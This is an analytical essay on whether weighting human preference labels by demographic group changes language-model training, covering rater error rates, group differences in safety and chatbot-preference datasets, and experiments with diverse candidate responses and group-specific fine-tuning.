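Random slips make groups look more alike than they are. If a share *q* of a group really prefers A, and each label has a probability *e* of being a slip, the expected share of labels for A is

$$p = e + (1-2e)\,q$$

If two groups have the same slip rate *e*, the recorded gap between them is the real gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If all the changes in the memory study were slips, the 68% repeat rate would imply a slip rate of 20%, and recorded gaps would be 60% of the real ones. In the example with 100 raters, shares of 65% and 10% would be recorded as 59% and 26%, so the gap would be 33 points instead of 55. Detecting a real gap of 20 points on one comparison would take about 270 raters from each group instead of 95.

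If both groups slip at the same rate, the weight at which the minority's choice wins stays at 1.5, because slips pull both groups towards an even split by the same factor. Unequal rates change that weight. If the majority slips 10% of the time and the minority 30%, perhaps because the minority is working in a second language, the recorded shares are 62% and 34%, and the minority's labels need a weight of 3 for its choice to win.

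Unequal error rates can also make groups with the same preferences appear to differ. If 80% of both groups prefer A, but one group mistakenly picks the other response 5% of the time and the other group does so 25% of the time, A will get 77% of the first group's labels and 65% of the second's. Ghafouri and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency. But that analysis had only 97 raters, and the measure was not based on repeat labels.

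Giving a small group more weight also magnifies its members' mistakes. When the minority's weight is 2, as when it makes up a third of the population, B should win, but if everyone makes mistakes 20% of the time, A wins about a third of such comparisons. At a weight of 4, the random error in A's share is larger, but B's lead grows even more, so A wins only about 7% of the time. Mistakes are most likely to change the winner when the weight is close to the value at which A and B tie.

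The danger is greater when very few raters represent a group. In the earlier case where two raters out of 100 represented a fifth of the population, each had a weight of 10. At a 20% slip rate, there is a 36% chance that at least one slips on a given comparison, and a single slip moves the result by 10 percentage points. Independent slips partly cancel out over many comparisons, but errors caused by misunderstanding the instructions do not.

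### What would settle the matter

Developers could learn much of what they need to know by having raters label some comparisons twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, preferably in another session, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

An estimate from one person's 20 repeats is imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. But 20 raters from a minority group would provide 400 repeats, which lowers the standard error for the group to 2 or 3 points if the repeats are roughly independent. That is precise enough to detect a large difference in slip rates between groups and to correct the observed gap for it.

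In a useful trial, members of several groups would label the same comparisons twice, a week or two apart, with the order of the responses swapped and the option to say that either is fine. The researchers could then check whether the same comparisons divided the groups both times, as they would if the gaps came from settled preferences rather than independent slips.

Even this test would miss some errors. A rater who misreads an instruction may misread it the same way twice, and one who is exhausted at the first session may still be exhausted two weeks later. Changing the wording between sessions would help with misreadings. For exhaustion, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether choices drift over a working session or after a run of distressing prompts.

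Developers who can't afford to have raters label the same items again can use a few rough signs that a label is unstable. Raters in the memory study changed their minds more often about slight preferences, and Boerstler and colleagues found that choices were less stable when people considered them difficult or took longer over them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who went back and forth between two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often. A developer could give such labels less weight, but only with care, because people also hesitate over questions that matter to them.

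## How much disagreement follows demographic groups

Even if raters would give the same answers weeks later, their disagreement justifies group weights only if the groups tend to answer differently. Researchers have found such differences in several large datasets, most of them safety or toxicity ratings, but a rater's group usually predicts their individual answers poorly.

### Group patterns in safety ratings

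*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation from DICES, Google's collection of safety ratings. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user came back. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. The gaps by gender (61% of women, 55% of men) and age (67% of the oldest raters, 55% of the youngest) were smaller.

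The history of racist violence plausibly explains the racial gap, but the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration. If the two groups did not differ, chance would still produce a 34-point gap on about 2% of evenly divided conversations, which could be as many as seven of the 350 that these people rated.

Across all 350 conversations, the pattern is much weaker. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant group association index for any age group or for either gender. Among racial groups, only Latine raters had a significant index (1.14), but it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers found larger differences when they combined race with gender.

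| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group (alpha) | Agreement with other raters | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The White men agreed with one another mainly because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". The nine Asian women had hardly any view in common that giving their labels more weight could amplify. Homan and colleagues analyzed both parts of DICES with a multilevel model and also found strong effects for combinations of race and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women.

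Which group looks cohesive also depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other racial groups did when agreement was measured by alpha. When Aroyo and colleagues instead measured the share of raters who gave the most popular answer, White raters stood out as cohesive.

Region has a more consistent effect, at least on judgments of offensiveness. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same index to social-media comments rated by 4,309 people in 21 countries, with about 24 raters per comment. The index was significantly above 1 for six of the eight world regions, and three remained so after the correction. The highest was 1.36, for sub-Saharan Africa. But raters from that region still disagreed a great deal with one another. Their alpha was only 0.142 among themselves, compared with 0.104 with raters from other regions.

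Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that ethnicity and gender are consistent causes of polarization in four datasets, but their tables support a weaker claim. Results for race are significant in three of the four datasets, and the fourth has a figure only for White raters. Results for gender are significant in two. The effects are also mostly small. In DICES-990, polarization within each gender differed from polarization within random groups by about 3% of the possible range above the random level (0.028 for men and −0.025 for women). The highest value, 0.53 for transgender raters, comes from 31 ratings.

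The direction of a group's value can also change between the two parts of DICES. Black raters have a value of −0.043 in DICES-350 and +0.091 in DICES-990. The two parts used different raters and conversations, but a developer would need to know which result to expect from the next rater pool. Some of the published figures may also be wrong, since the detailed tables for the two parts have identical entries for several groups, including multiracial raters.

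### Preferences between chatbots

Groups that differ in their safety ratings may not differ in their preference labels. A group that rates every response more strictly may still rank two responses in the same order as everyone else, and RLHF uses only the order.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain to compare chatbots, in a project called HUMAINE. Each participant picked a topic and talked to two unnamed chatbots side by side, sending every message to both. After at least three turns, the participant chose a winner or declared a tie, first on four qualities such as communication style and then overall. The study covered 28 chatbots and 22 demographic groups, each defined by country and one of age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

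Age divided people most. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people.

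A shift of 2.8 places is noticeable but moderate. If two rankings of 28 chatbots were unrelated, a chatbot's place would differ between them by about 9.3 on average. Older and younger raters therefore largely agreed about which chatbots were good.

To estimate these differences, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and for the participant's groups. The advantage of chatbot *i* over chatbot *j* for a given participant is

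$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j)$$

where θ is a chatbot's general appeal and Δ*u* is the sum of three adjustments, one each for the participant's age group, ethnic group and political group. The chances of a win and a tie are then

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

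where a larger ν makes ties more common. Each participant's age, ethnicity and politics enter the formula together, so the model can separate the effect of being older from the effect of being conservative, even if many older participants are conservative.

The model is hierarchical because it also estimates how much each attribute matters in general. It multiplies all the age adjustments by one scale factor, τ, and ethnicity and politics each have their own. If age groups hardly differ, τ for age falls towards zero and shrinks every age adjustment, which is a form of partial pooling. The researchers then use post-stratification to match the census.

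A small difference in taste can reverse the order of two similar chatbots. For example, if ties make up 10% of outcomes, a chatbot with an advantage of 0.05 over another wins about 47% of comparisons and loses 43%. If an age group's adjustments lower that advantage by 0.1, the two percentages swap. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots in HUMAINE were about this close, and Petrova and colleagues describe them as statistically indistinguishable.

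Some of the shifts in rank are therefore probably noise. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so a typical chatbot appeared in about 130 to 190 of them. Its win rate within one group therefore has a standard error of about 4 percentage points before the model's adjustments. The researchers publish no margins of error for the shifts. Still, the groups were similar in size, so noise alone doesn't easily explain why the figure for age is about twice the other two.

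The participants' choice of topics is another possible explanation. If older people ask more about health and younger people more about programming, they could rank chatbots differently even if they have the same taste in answers. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of participants' opening prompts into 22 topics and found that certain groups were more likely than others to raise some topics, though every topic had contributors from varied backgrounds. Asking people to discuss their values or something controversial also clearly changed what they wrote about. Comparing age groups within the same topic would show how much of the HUMAINE result remains.

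Participants also saw how fast each chatbot replied, and a preference for fast answers would not help decide which text a model should produce. The study did not record gender as one of its groups, so it can't confirm or contradict the findings on gender in DICES. The authors all work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants and supplied those in this study. The company would benefit if developers decided they needed demographically balanced samples, though the team has released its data for others to check.

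The subjects that divided raters in DICES rarely came up in these conversations, about 72% of which were requests for information. Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. A developer who finds a racial divide in safety ratings cannot assume that ordinary preference labels will show the same divide, and age may matter more in those labels.

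### What group membership leaves unexplained

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They recorded ten demographic traits, including race, income and politics, and measured psychological traits such as empathy and moral values. Together, these traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings. Allowing the traits to interact raised the figure to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27%.

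People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. The model-fitting procedure did not select race, religion, income or sexual orientation as predictors on their own.

Li and colleagues reply that the study's design limits how high the 2.3% could go, because most of the variation lies between prompts. They chose the 150 prompts to range from harmless to plainly dangerous. A rater's age is the same for every prompt, so age alone can only help explain why some raters are stricter on average than others.

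Demographic traits still predict ratings poorly, even though this point about the statistic is fair. Suppose raters' average strictness accounted for 15% of the variance. The traits' 2.3% would then be about a sixth of what they could possibly explain, which still leaves out most of the difference between raters. Li and colleagues do not report how much of the variance average strictness actually accounts for.

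Their data also contain evidence of consistent personal differences. Given 100 of one person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other 50 ratings with an average error of about 20 points. The error was about 25 points when it was given the average rater's scores for the same 100 prompts instead.

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, found wide variation within demographic groups in DICES. They calculated the correlation between each of 112 raters' safety judgments and GPT-4's. These correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all raters and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the ten combinations of race and gender, so splitting the pool into groups did little to reduce the spread. If race and gender strongly influenced how closely raters matched GPT-4, raters in the same group should have had similar correlations.

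This is indirect evidence, since two raters can match GPT-4 equally well and still disagree with each other. The groups had only about 11 members each, so chance could produce most of the differences between their standard deviations. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is too small to show whether GPT-4 matches some groups better than others.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed four datasets of harmful language using a model that estimates each rater's general leniency. In two of the datasets, with 262 and 1,385 raters, no trait had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis of the smaller dataset had reported demographic effects, and Maurer and colleagues think the results may differ because their model accounts for individual leniency. If a few unusually strict raters happen to be older and each labels many items, their personal strictness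 can look like an effect of age in a model that treats those labels as independent. But Maurer and colleagues' method pushes weak effects towards zero, so it could miss small but real differences between groups.

Research on taste in other areas has found something similar. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analyzed about 20,000 people's judgments of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. A model built a numerical profile of each person from a small number of judgments. In one dataset, the profile explained 71% of the variation in how much people preferred male or female faces, but it placed raters in one of four groups defined by sex and sexual orientation with only 33% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. In other datasets, the profile contained almost no information about age, sex or race. Taste in faces and paintings may not work like taste in chatbot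 answers, but the result shows that people can have strong and predictable preferences that their demographic group doesn't reveal.

Relevant experience may be more useful to record than demographics. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers from chatbots and human therapists. Age, gender and education did not significantly predict the ratings, but having been in therapy did. In PluriHarms, the strongest positive predictors were experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media.

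### How a small effect can change the winner

The majorities of two groups can prefer different responses even when group membership explains little of the variance in choices. If 57.5% of one group and 42.5% of another group of equal size prefer response A to response B, group membership explains only 2.3% of the variance, the same as the trait figure in PluriHarms.

With two equal groups, the share of variance that membership explains is

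$$R^2 = \frac{(p_1 - p_2)^2}{4\,\bar{p}\,(1 - \bar{p})}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that prefer A, and *p̄* is their average. The gap is squared, so a 15-point difference shrinks to about 2%. The formula also takes no account of which side of 50% each group is on, and that decides whether their favorites differ.

| Prefer A in each group | Variance explained by group | Favorites |
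|---|---|---|
| 57.5% and 42.5% | 2.3% | A and B |
| 72.5% and 57.5% | 2.5% | A in both |
| 65% and 10% (the 80/20 example) | 19% | A and B |

The last row shows the example with 100 raters, accounting for the unequal group sizes. Even there, group membership explains only about one fifth of the variance. A low share of explained variance therefore doesn't prove that group weights would be pointless.

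But when a small group difference changes the winner, the change may do little for the people it is meant to help. In the first row, 42.5% of each group prefers the other group's favorite. Switching from A to B would please only 15 more people in every 100 in the second group and disappoint 15 more in the first. Training would enlarge this narrow win, as it does any close result. A modest effect across all prompts gives a developer a reason to avoid training hard on near ties, but only a weak reason to favor one group.

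The case for weights is stronger if the disagreement is concentrated in a few topics. Suppose the groups split 80–20 and 20–80 on one prompt in 20 and don't differ on the rest. Group membership then explains 36% of the variance on the divisive prompts but only 1.8% over the whole dataset. A regression that estimates only the average difference between the groups would attribute even less of the variance to membership, about 0.1%, because the average gap is just 3 points. Weighting labels only on the divisive prompts could make a real difference to the group.

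It is less certain that real disagreement is concentrated like this. The lynching conversation fits the pattern, and about 22% of the conversations in DICES-350 were on racial topics, so the dataset could be used to test it properly. In PluriHarms, raters' race, sexual orientation and politics changed how heavily they weighed harm to children, but Li and colleagues describe such interactions as small. Maurer and colleagues found that the number of hateful words in a comment affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. These results make topic-specific weights more promising than a single weight, but they don't show that the gaps are large enough to justify weighting by topic.

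### Combined attributes and false positives

Looking at one attribute at a time can hide differences. In one of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues studied, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ones than younger liberals. These effects largely cancel in the overall average, so age seems not to matter. Similarly, in DICES, Black and Latine women agreed with one another more than Black and Latine raters as a whole did, while White and Asian women agreed less than White and Asian raters as a whole. This may help to explain why gender showed no clear pattern on its own.

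HUMAINE's model adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't detect effects specific to a combination of groups, such as a preference shared by older Black participants but not by older people or Black people in general.

Combining attributes quickly produces tiny groups. The 104 raters in DICES-350 divide into ten groups by race and gender, of 4 to 16 people each. Splitting those groups into three age bands would leave an average of three or four people in each. Homan and colleagues report that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them, so one or two unusual people could produce that result.

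More combinations also mean more tests, and about one in ten of GRASP's significance tests would pass the 5% threshold by chance, instead of the usual one in twenty. This is because the direction of each test is chosen after seeing the result, and only random shuffles that are more extreme in that direction are counted. Five of the ten combinations of race and gender passed, when chance would predict about one, so at least one of these results probably reflects a real difference. But only the result for White men, which is based on nine people, survived the correction for multiple tests.

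Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that tests based on reshuffling took too much computing time, so they compared each group's value with the average from 100 random splits of the raters. As they describe the test, drawing more random splits shrinks its margin of error, so a trivial difference could become statistically significant even if no raters were added.

An apparent difference between groups can also come from how researchers assign comments to raters. Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters gave lower hate-speech scores to comments with many misspellings, slang words and foreign characters, but this turned out to be an accident of which raters had received which comments. A model trained with group weights based on this pattern would have learned something false about how Hindus rate such comments.

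Repeating the analysis on new people is a better safeguard than any correction. Maurer and colleagues randomly split 4,309 raters into two demographically similar halves and analyzed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. The only rater trait with a clear effect on its own in both halves was how much people cared about protecting the vulnerable, a moral attitude rather than a demographic category.

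### What would settle it

A decisive study would collect choices between responses instead of safety ratings. All raters would compare responses to the same prompts, so that differences in what people ask about could not be mistaken for differences in taste. Detecting a 15-point gap on a single prompt takes about 170 raters from each group. Few developers could afford that for many prompts, but they could use fewer raters on each of several hundred prompts about one subject, and record which response in each pair was, for example, more cautious or more blunt. The Community Alignment dataset already allows a rough version of this study for national differences.

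Researchers should name the groups and subjects they expect to matter before they see the labels, then check the results on a second set of raters. They should also compare how often the groups' favorites differ with how often this happens between random groups of the same size, because random groups will often have opposite favorites by chance.

The most useful test for a developer would compare how well four models predict labels held out of training. The first would use no information about the rater, the second would use the rater's groups, the third would also let each group's effect vary by topic, and the fourth would add some of the rater's earlier choices. If the third model beat the second on a few topics, group weights might help on those topics. If only the earlier choices improved the predictions, the developer would do better to model individual raters.

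## Whether weighting changes the trained model

A label can only record a choice among the responses the rater saw. If all those responses reflect the same values, raters with other values can't show what they want, and giving their labels more weight can't supply the missing option. Even when a group's labels differ from everyone else's, the difference affects users only if it carries through training into the model.

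### Whether the responses let groups differ

Zhang and colleagues, the Meta researchers who built the Community Alignment dataset, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. A rater shown nothing but secular replies can only pick the best of them.

To see how often this happens, the researchers compared people with models on two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from an international survey of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

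The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four responses. The researchers had prepared three of these, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer. A person's score on a dimension ran from 0, for someone who always chose the traditional or survival response, to 1, for someone who always chose the opposite.

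In all five countries, people's scores centered near the balanced position but spread widely in every direction. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. In English, the models' average scores were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. Fifty-nine percent of people were more traditional than every model, more concerned with security, or both. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave answers that were more traditional and more concerned with security.

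The main analysis leaves out the cases where participants chose the default Llama response, so the result doesn't mean that 59% of people would dislike the models' answers. The individual scores are also noisy, because each person probably saw only about seven prompts per dimension. If people picked at random among the three prepared responses, their scores would vary around the middle with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

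The figures for candidate sets matter more for preference labels because raters usually see at most four responses. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from the same model, an average of 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and only about 8% of pairs would compare a traditional response with another kind. Tripling the weight of traditional raters' labels would therefore mostly increase the influence of their preferences about length and format.

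Zhang and colleagues tried three settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and found that higher settings did not consistently bring in more values.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether models could learn each of the four values from preference data. They took opening prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o act as the rater, always choosing the response closer to a given value. They trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways:

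- prompt steering, which puts ten examples of chosen responses in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters alone
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen responses
- DPO
- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own responses to the same prompt

All four methods failed with ordinary candidate responses. GPT-4o judged the adapted models' answers closer to the target value than the original model's answers only about half the time, the rate expected if training had no effect. The result was no better with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models.

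The simulated rater supplied every label, so in effect a group with traditional values had all the weight. The models still did not learn to give traditional answers, which is strong evidence that weighting has limits.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem by changing the responses. Ordinary sampling draws each response independently, so a model with a strong tendency produces four similar answers. In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response makes another like it less likely to appear in the same set. To achieve this, the researchers simply prompted one Llama model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. After training on the new sets, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

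GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the finished models. Comparing the candidate sets is reasonable because they all had the same judge, but the results don't show that people with traditional values would like the new answers. On 120 comparisons that the researchers had labeled by hand, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time about traditional and secular-rational values and 78% of the time about survival and self-expression.

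With negatively correlated sampling, about 40% of the sets still had no traditional response, and which values count as diverse depends on the model that writes the responses. Adding a response can also change which one wins, as adding green did in the earlier example with three colors. Developers who choose the candidate responses therefore have some of the same power as those who choose the weights.

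The Community Alignment dataset uses this method for the first turn of each conversation, where raters chose among three deliberately varied responses and a default one. Its 3,603 raters made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. A trial of group weights could start from this dataset, because raters had real differences to choose between and it includes their demographics.

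### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, studied how differences between groups of real raters affect trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that a response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased or helpful. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses.

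Lack of variety was probably less of a problem here, because the researchers used a model without safety filtering and gave it five kinds of instruction, including to answer as an empathetic person and as someone who believes in patriarchy.

Ali and colleagues analyzed the ratings with a mixed-effects regression that accounted for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together. The table shows the seven statistically significant differences between groups. Its last column converts each odds ratio into a percentage, assuming 40% of the comparison group agreed with the description.

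| Raters | Compared with | Description of the response | Odds ratio | Would agree, if 40% of the comparison group did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
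| Black raters | White raters | Sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
| Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

The 18% in the first result is a reduction in odds, which in this illustration is a gap of 5 percentage points. The paper incorrectly describes it as men rating responses 18% less toxic than women did. The regressions tested 70 differences, and chance alone would produce about one result as strong as the weakest of these seven, so most of the seven are probably real. Only three would clearly remain significant after a strict correction for 70 tests: those for bias, helpfulness and Black raters' judgments of sensitivity. The training experiment used none of those three.

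For that experiment, they used DPO to fine-tune seven small open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate version of each model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from each of the two groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 1 and marked whether or not it showed emotional awareness.

On average, the models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, which means that GPT-4o-mini judged about five more of their answers in every 100 to be emotionally aware. The models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

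So changing whose ratings go into training changes the model. A group weight should usually have a smaller effect, because this experiment replaced all of one group's ratings with another's. In a pool with equal numbers of ratings from women and men, doubling the women's weight raises their share of the total from 50% to 67%. If toxicity changed in proportion to that increase, it would fall by only about 0.006.

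Training on such small datasets can also change a model's performance on unrelated tasks. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 general-knowledge and reasoning questions. The accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-14B, rose by 4.5 points after training on White raters' judgments of emotional awareness and by 1.9 points after training on Black raters' judgments. The main results are averages over seven models, which makes them more reliable than any one model's score, but shifts like these are a reason for caution about gaps of 3 to 5 points.

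### Why generous raters produced lower-scoring models

Black and conservative raters gave responses higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One explanation is that generous raters approve of more responses. If strict raters approve only of warm responses, while generous raters also approve of adequate ones, then training on the generous ratings does less to make a model warm. The results for gender also fit this explanation, since men called fewer responses toxic and models trained on their ratings were more toxic.

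But DPO learns from pairs of responses, and a rater's generosity cancels out if the same person rated both responses in a pair. Generosity could therefore affect the models only if Ali and colleagues paired ratings from different people.

Their description leaves this unclear. They call the higher-rated response accepted and the lower-rated one rejected, but don't explain whose ratings they compared. Nearly all the pairs must have combined ratings from different people or taken one of the responses from somewhere else, because a participant had at most about a 2% chance of rating two responses to the same prompt. There were five kinds of instruction, so each prompt had at most five responses, and each participant rated five responses drawn at random from the whole collection.

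Combining different people's ratings mixes the quality of a response with the strictness of its rater. A mediocre response that got a 4 from a generous rater would rank above a better one that got a 3 from a strict rater. If members of one group vary more in strictness, that group's pairs contain more errors, and a model trained on them learns less. Models trained on different groups' pairs could then differ even if the groups wanted the same things.

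The available figures don't show which explanation is right. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 among Black raters and 0.35 among White raters, so Black raters' judgments were less noisy by that measure. It was 0.33 among conservatives and 0.39 among liberals. The researchers report no such figures for emotional awareness, the quality on which these groups' models differed.

A lower score also doesn't show that a model served Black or conservative users worse. GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard of emotional awareness to every answer. Ali and colleagues compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but they did not ask members of the groups to judge the models trained on their ratings. A model that matched Black raters' standards could still have scored lower if those standards differ from GPT-4o-mini's. The paper describes the higher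 scores as improvements, which assumes that GPT-4o-mini's standard is the right one, even though group weights are meant to help decide whose standards to use.

### Keeping every rating

In another experiment, the researchers varied how they handled disagreement about toxicity. The table shows how far each of five methods reduced toxicity below that of the untrained models. The paper does not report how many training pairs each method produced, but its description of the data implies roughly how many labels each one kept.

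| Method | Labels kept | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains meaningful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But the amount of data explains at least part of the result. Keeping one rating per response involves no voting or averaging and leaves roughly a random third of the full dataset, yet the reduction in toxicity still falls from 0.242 to 0.146. Keeping only unanimous ratings discards about 95% of the labels, so a poor result is unsurprising. The researchers equalized the amount of data when they compared groups, but they describe no such control for these comparisons.

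Averaging works almost as well as keeping every label, even though it keeps no more labels than majority voting does, so the number of labels doesn't fully explain the results. Majority voting probably did badly because there was often no majority. Two raters who disagree always tie, and three people who pick at random from five options give three different answers 48% of the time. The researchers broke ties at random, so the "majority" rating was often one person's, which may be why majority voting did little better than keeping one rater's rating. Averaging uses all the ratings of a response.

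The experiment therefore shows that several ratings are better than one, which would be true even if all raters had the same values and disagreed only by mistake. It is good evidence for collecting and keeping more labels, but weak evidence that the models learned minority perspectives. Lower toxicity was also the researchers' own goal, and a model can become less toxic without representing any disagreement among raters.

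The benefit of a finer rating scale may have a similar cause. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. Finer scales produce fewer ties, so they may yield more usable pairs. The yes-or-no version also dropped every neutral rating.

### An equal vote for each group's classifier

In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), Agis Lerner, Dorner and colleagues tested a form of group weighting in content moderation. Raters read pairs of online comments that were nearly identical but mentioned different groups, such as Muslims and Lutherans, and judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and not the other. A thousand Americans each judged 20 pairs, drawn from 1,500 on which earlier raters had disagreed. The participants' age, education and politics were significantly related to their judgments,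 but their race and gender were not.

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the judgments, adding labels from an earlier, larger dataset to the training data. Most of those labels recorded what the rater thought an average American would say, so the classifiers learned to predict these guesses instead of personal opinions. For example, a classifier trained on women's labels predicts what women think an average American would say.

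The researchers trained nine classifiers on individual groups' labels, covering two genders, two racial categories, two age bands and three political affiliations, and one pooled classifier on everyone's labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on the two possible answers, so that guessing scores 50%. The classifier trained on a group's own labels predicted that group best for only two of the nine groups, White raters and raters under 38. The one trained on women's labels scored 62.0% on women's judgments, while the one trained on men's labels scored 62.7%. This is a problem for weighting, because giving a group's labels more influence should help the group only if a model can learn something about the group from them.

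Combining the nine classifiers by majority vote worked better. This ensemble was significantly more accurate than the pooled classifier for eight of the nine groups, and the average gain across all nine was about 3.5 points. It was also significantly better for 9 of 24 combinations of attributes, such as older White women who are Democrats, and significantly worse for none.

Agis Lerner and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may help by reducing the effect of some groups having given more labels than others. However, a vote among several classifiers often beats a single one even when groups play no part, because the classifiers make different mistakes. A fair comparison would be with nine classifiers trained on random sets of raters of the same sizes, but the researchers did not report one.

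The results fit this simpler explanation better. Most raters were White, so shifting influence away from them should have helped them least, but accuracy rose by 5.4 points for White raters and 4.0 points for everyone else. The ensemble also changed the groups' influence very little. Non-White raters made up about 33% of the pool. They supplied all the labels for one of the nine classifiers, none for another, and about a third for each of the other seven, assuming their share was similar across those seven. That gives them about 37% of the total influence, a small increase to explain a 4-point gain.

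In the same study, classifiers trained only on the 1,500 contested pairs scored between 48% and 52%, close to guessing. They learned something useful only after the researchers added easier pairs. This could be a problem for any weighting scheme, because group weights matter most when people are closely divided, and a model may learn least from those cases.

### Comparing the effects

The study by Ali and colleagues makes some comparison possible, because it measured several changes on the same toxicity scale.

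| Change in training | Further reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of yes-or-no | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |
| Every rating instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 |

In the DPO and GRPO comparison, the models were trained on ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness. All four technical choices had larger effects than replacing all the men's ratings with women's. The choice of raters mattered relatively more for emotional awareness. Training on everyone's ratings raised that score by 0.083, and the gaps between groups' models were more than half that size.

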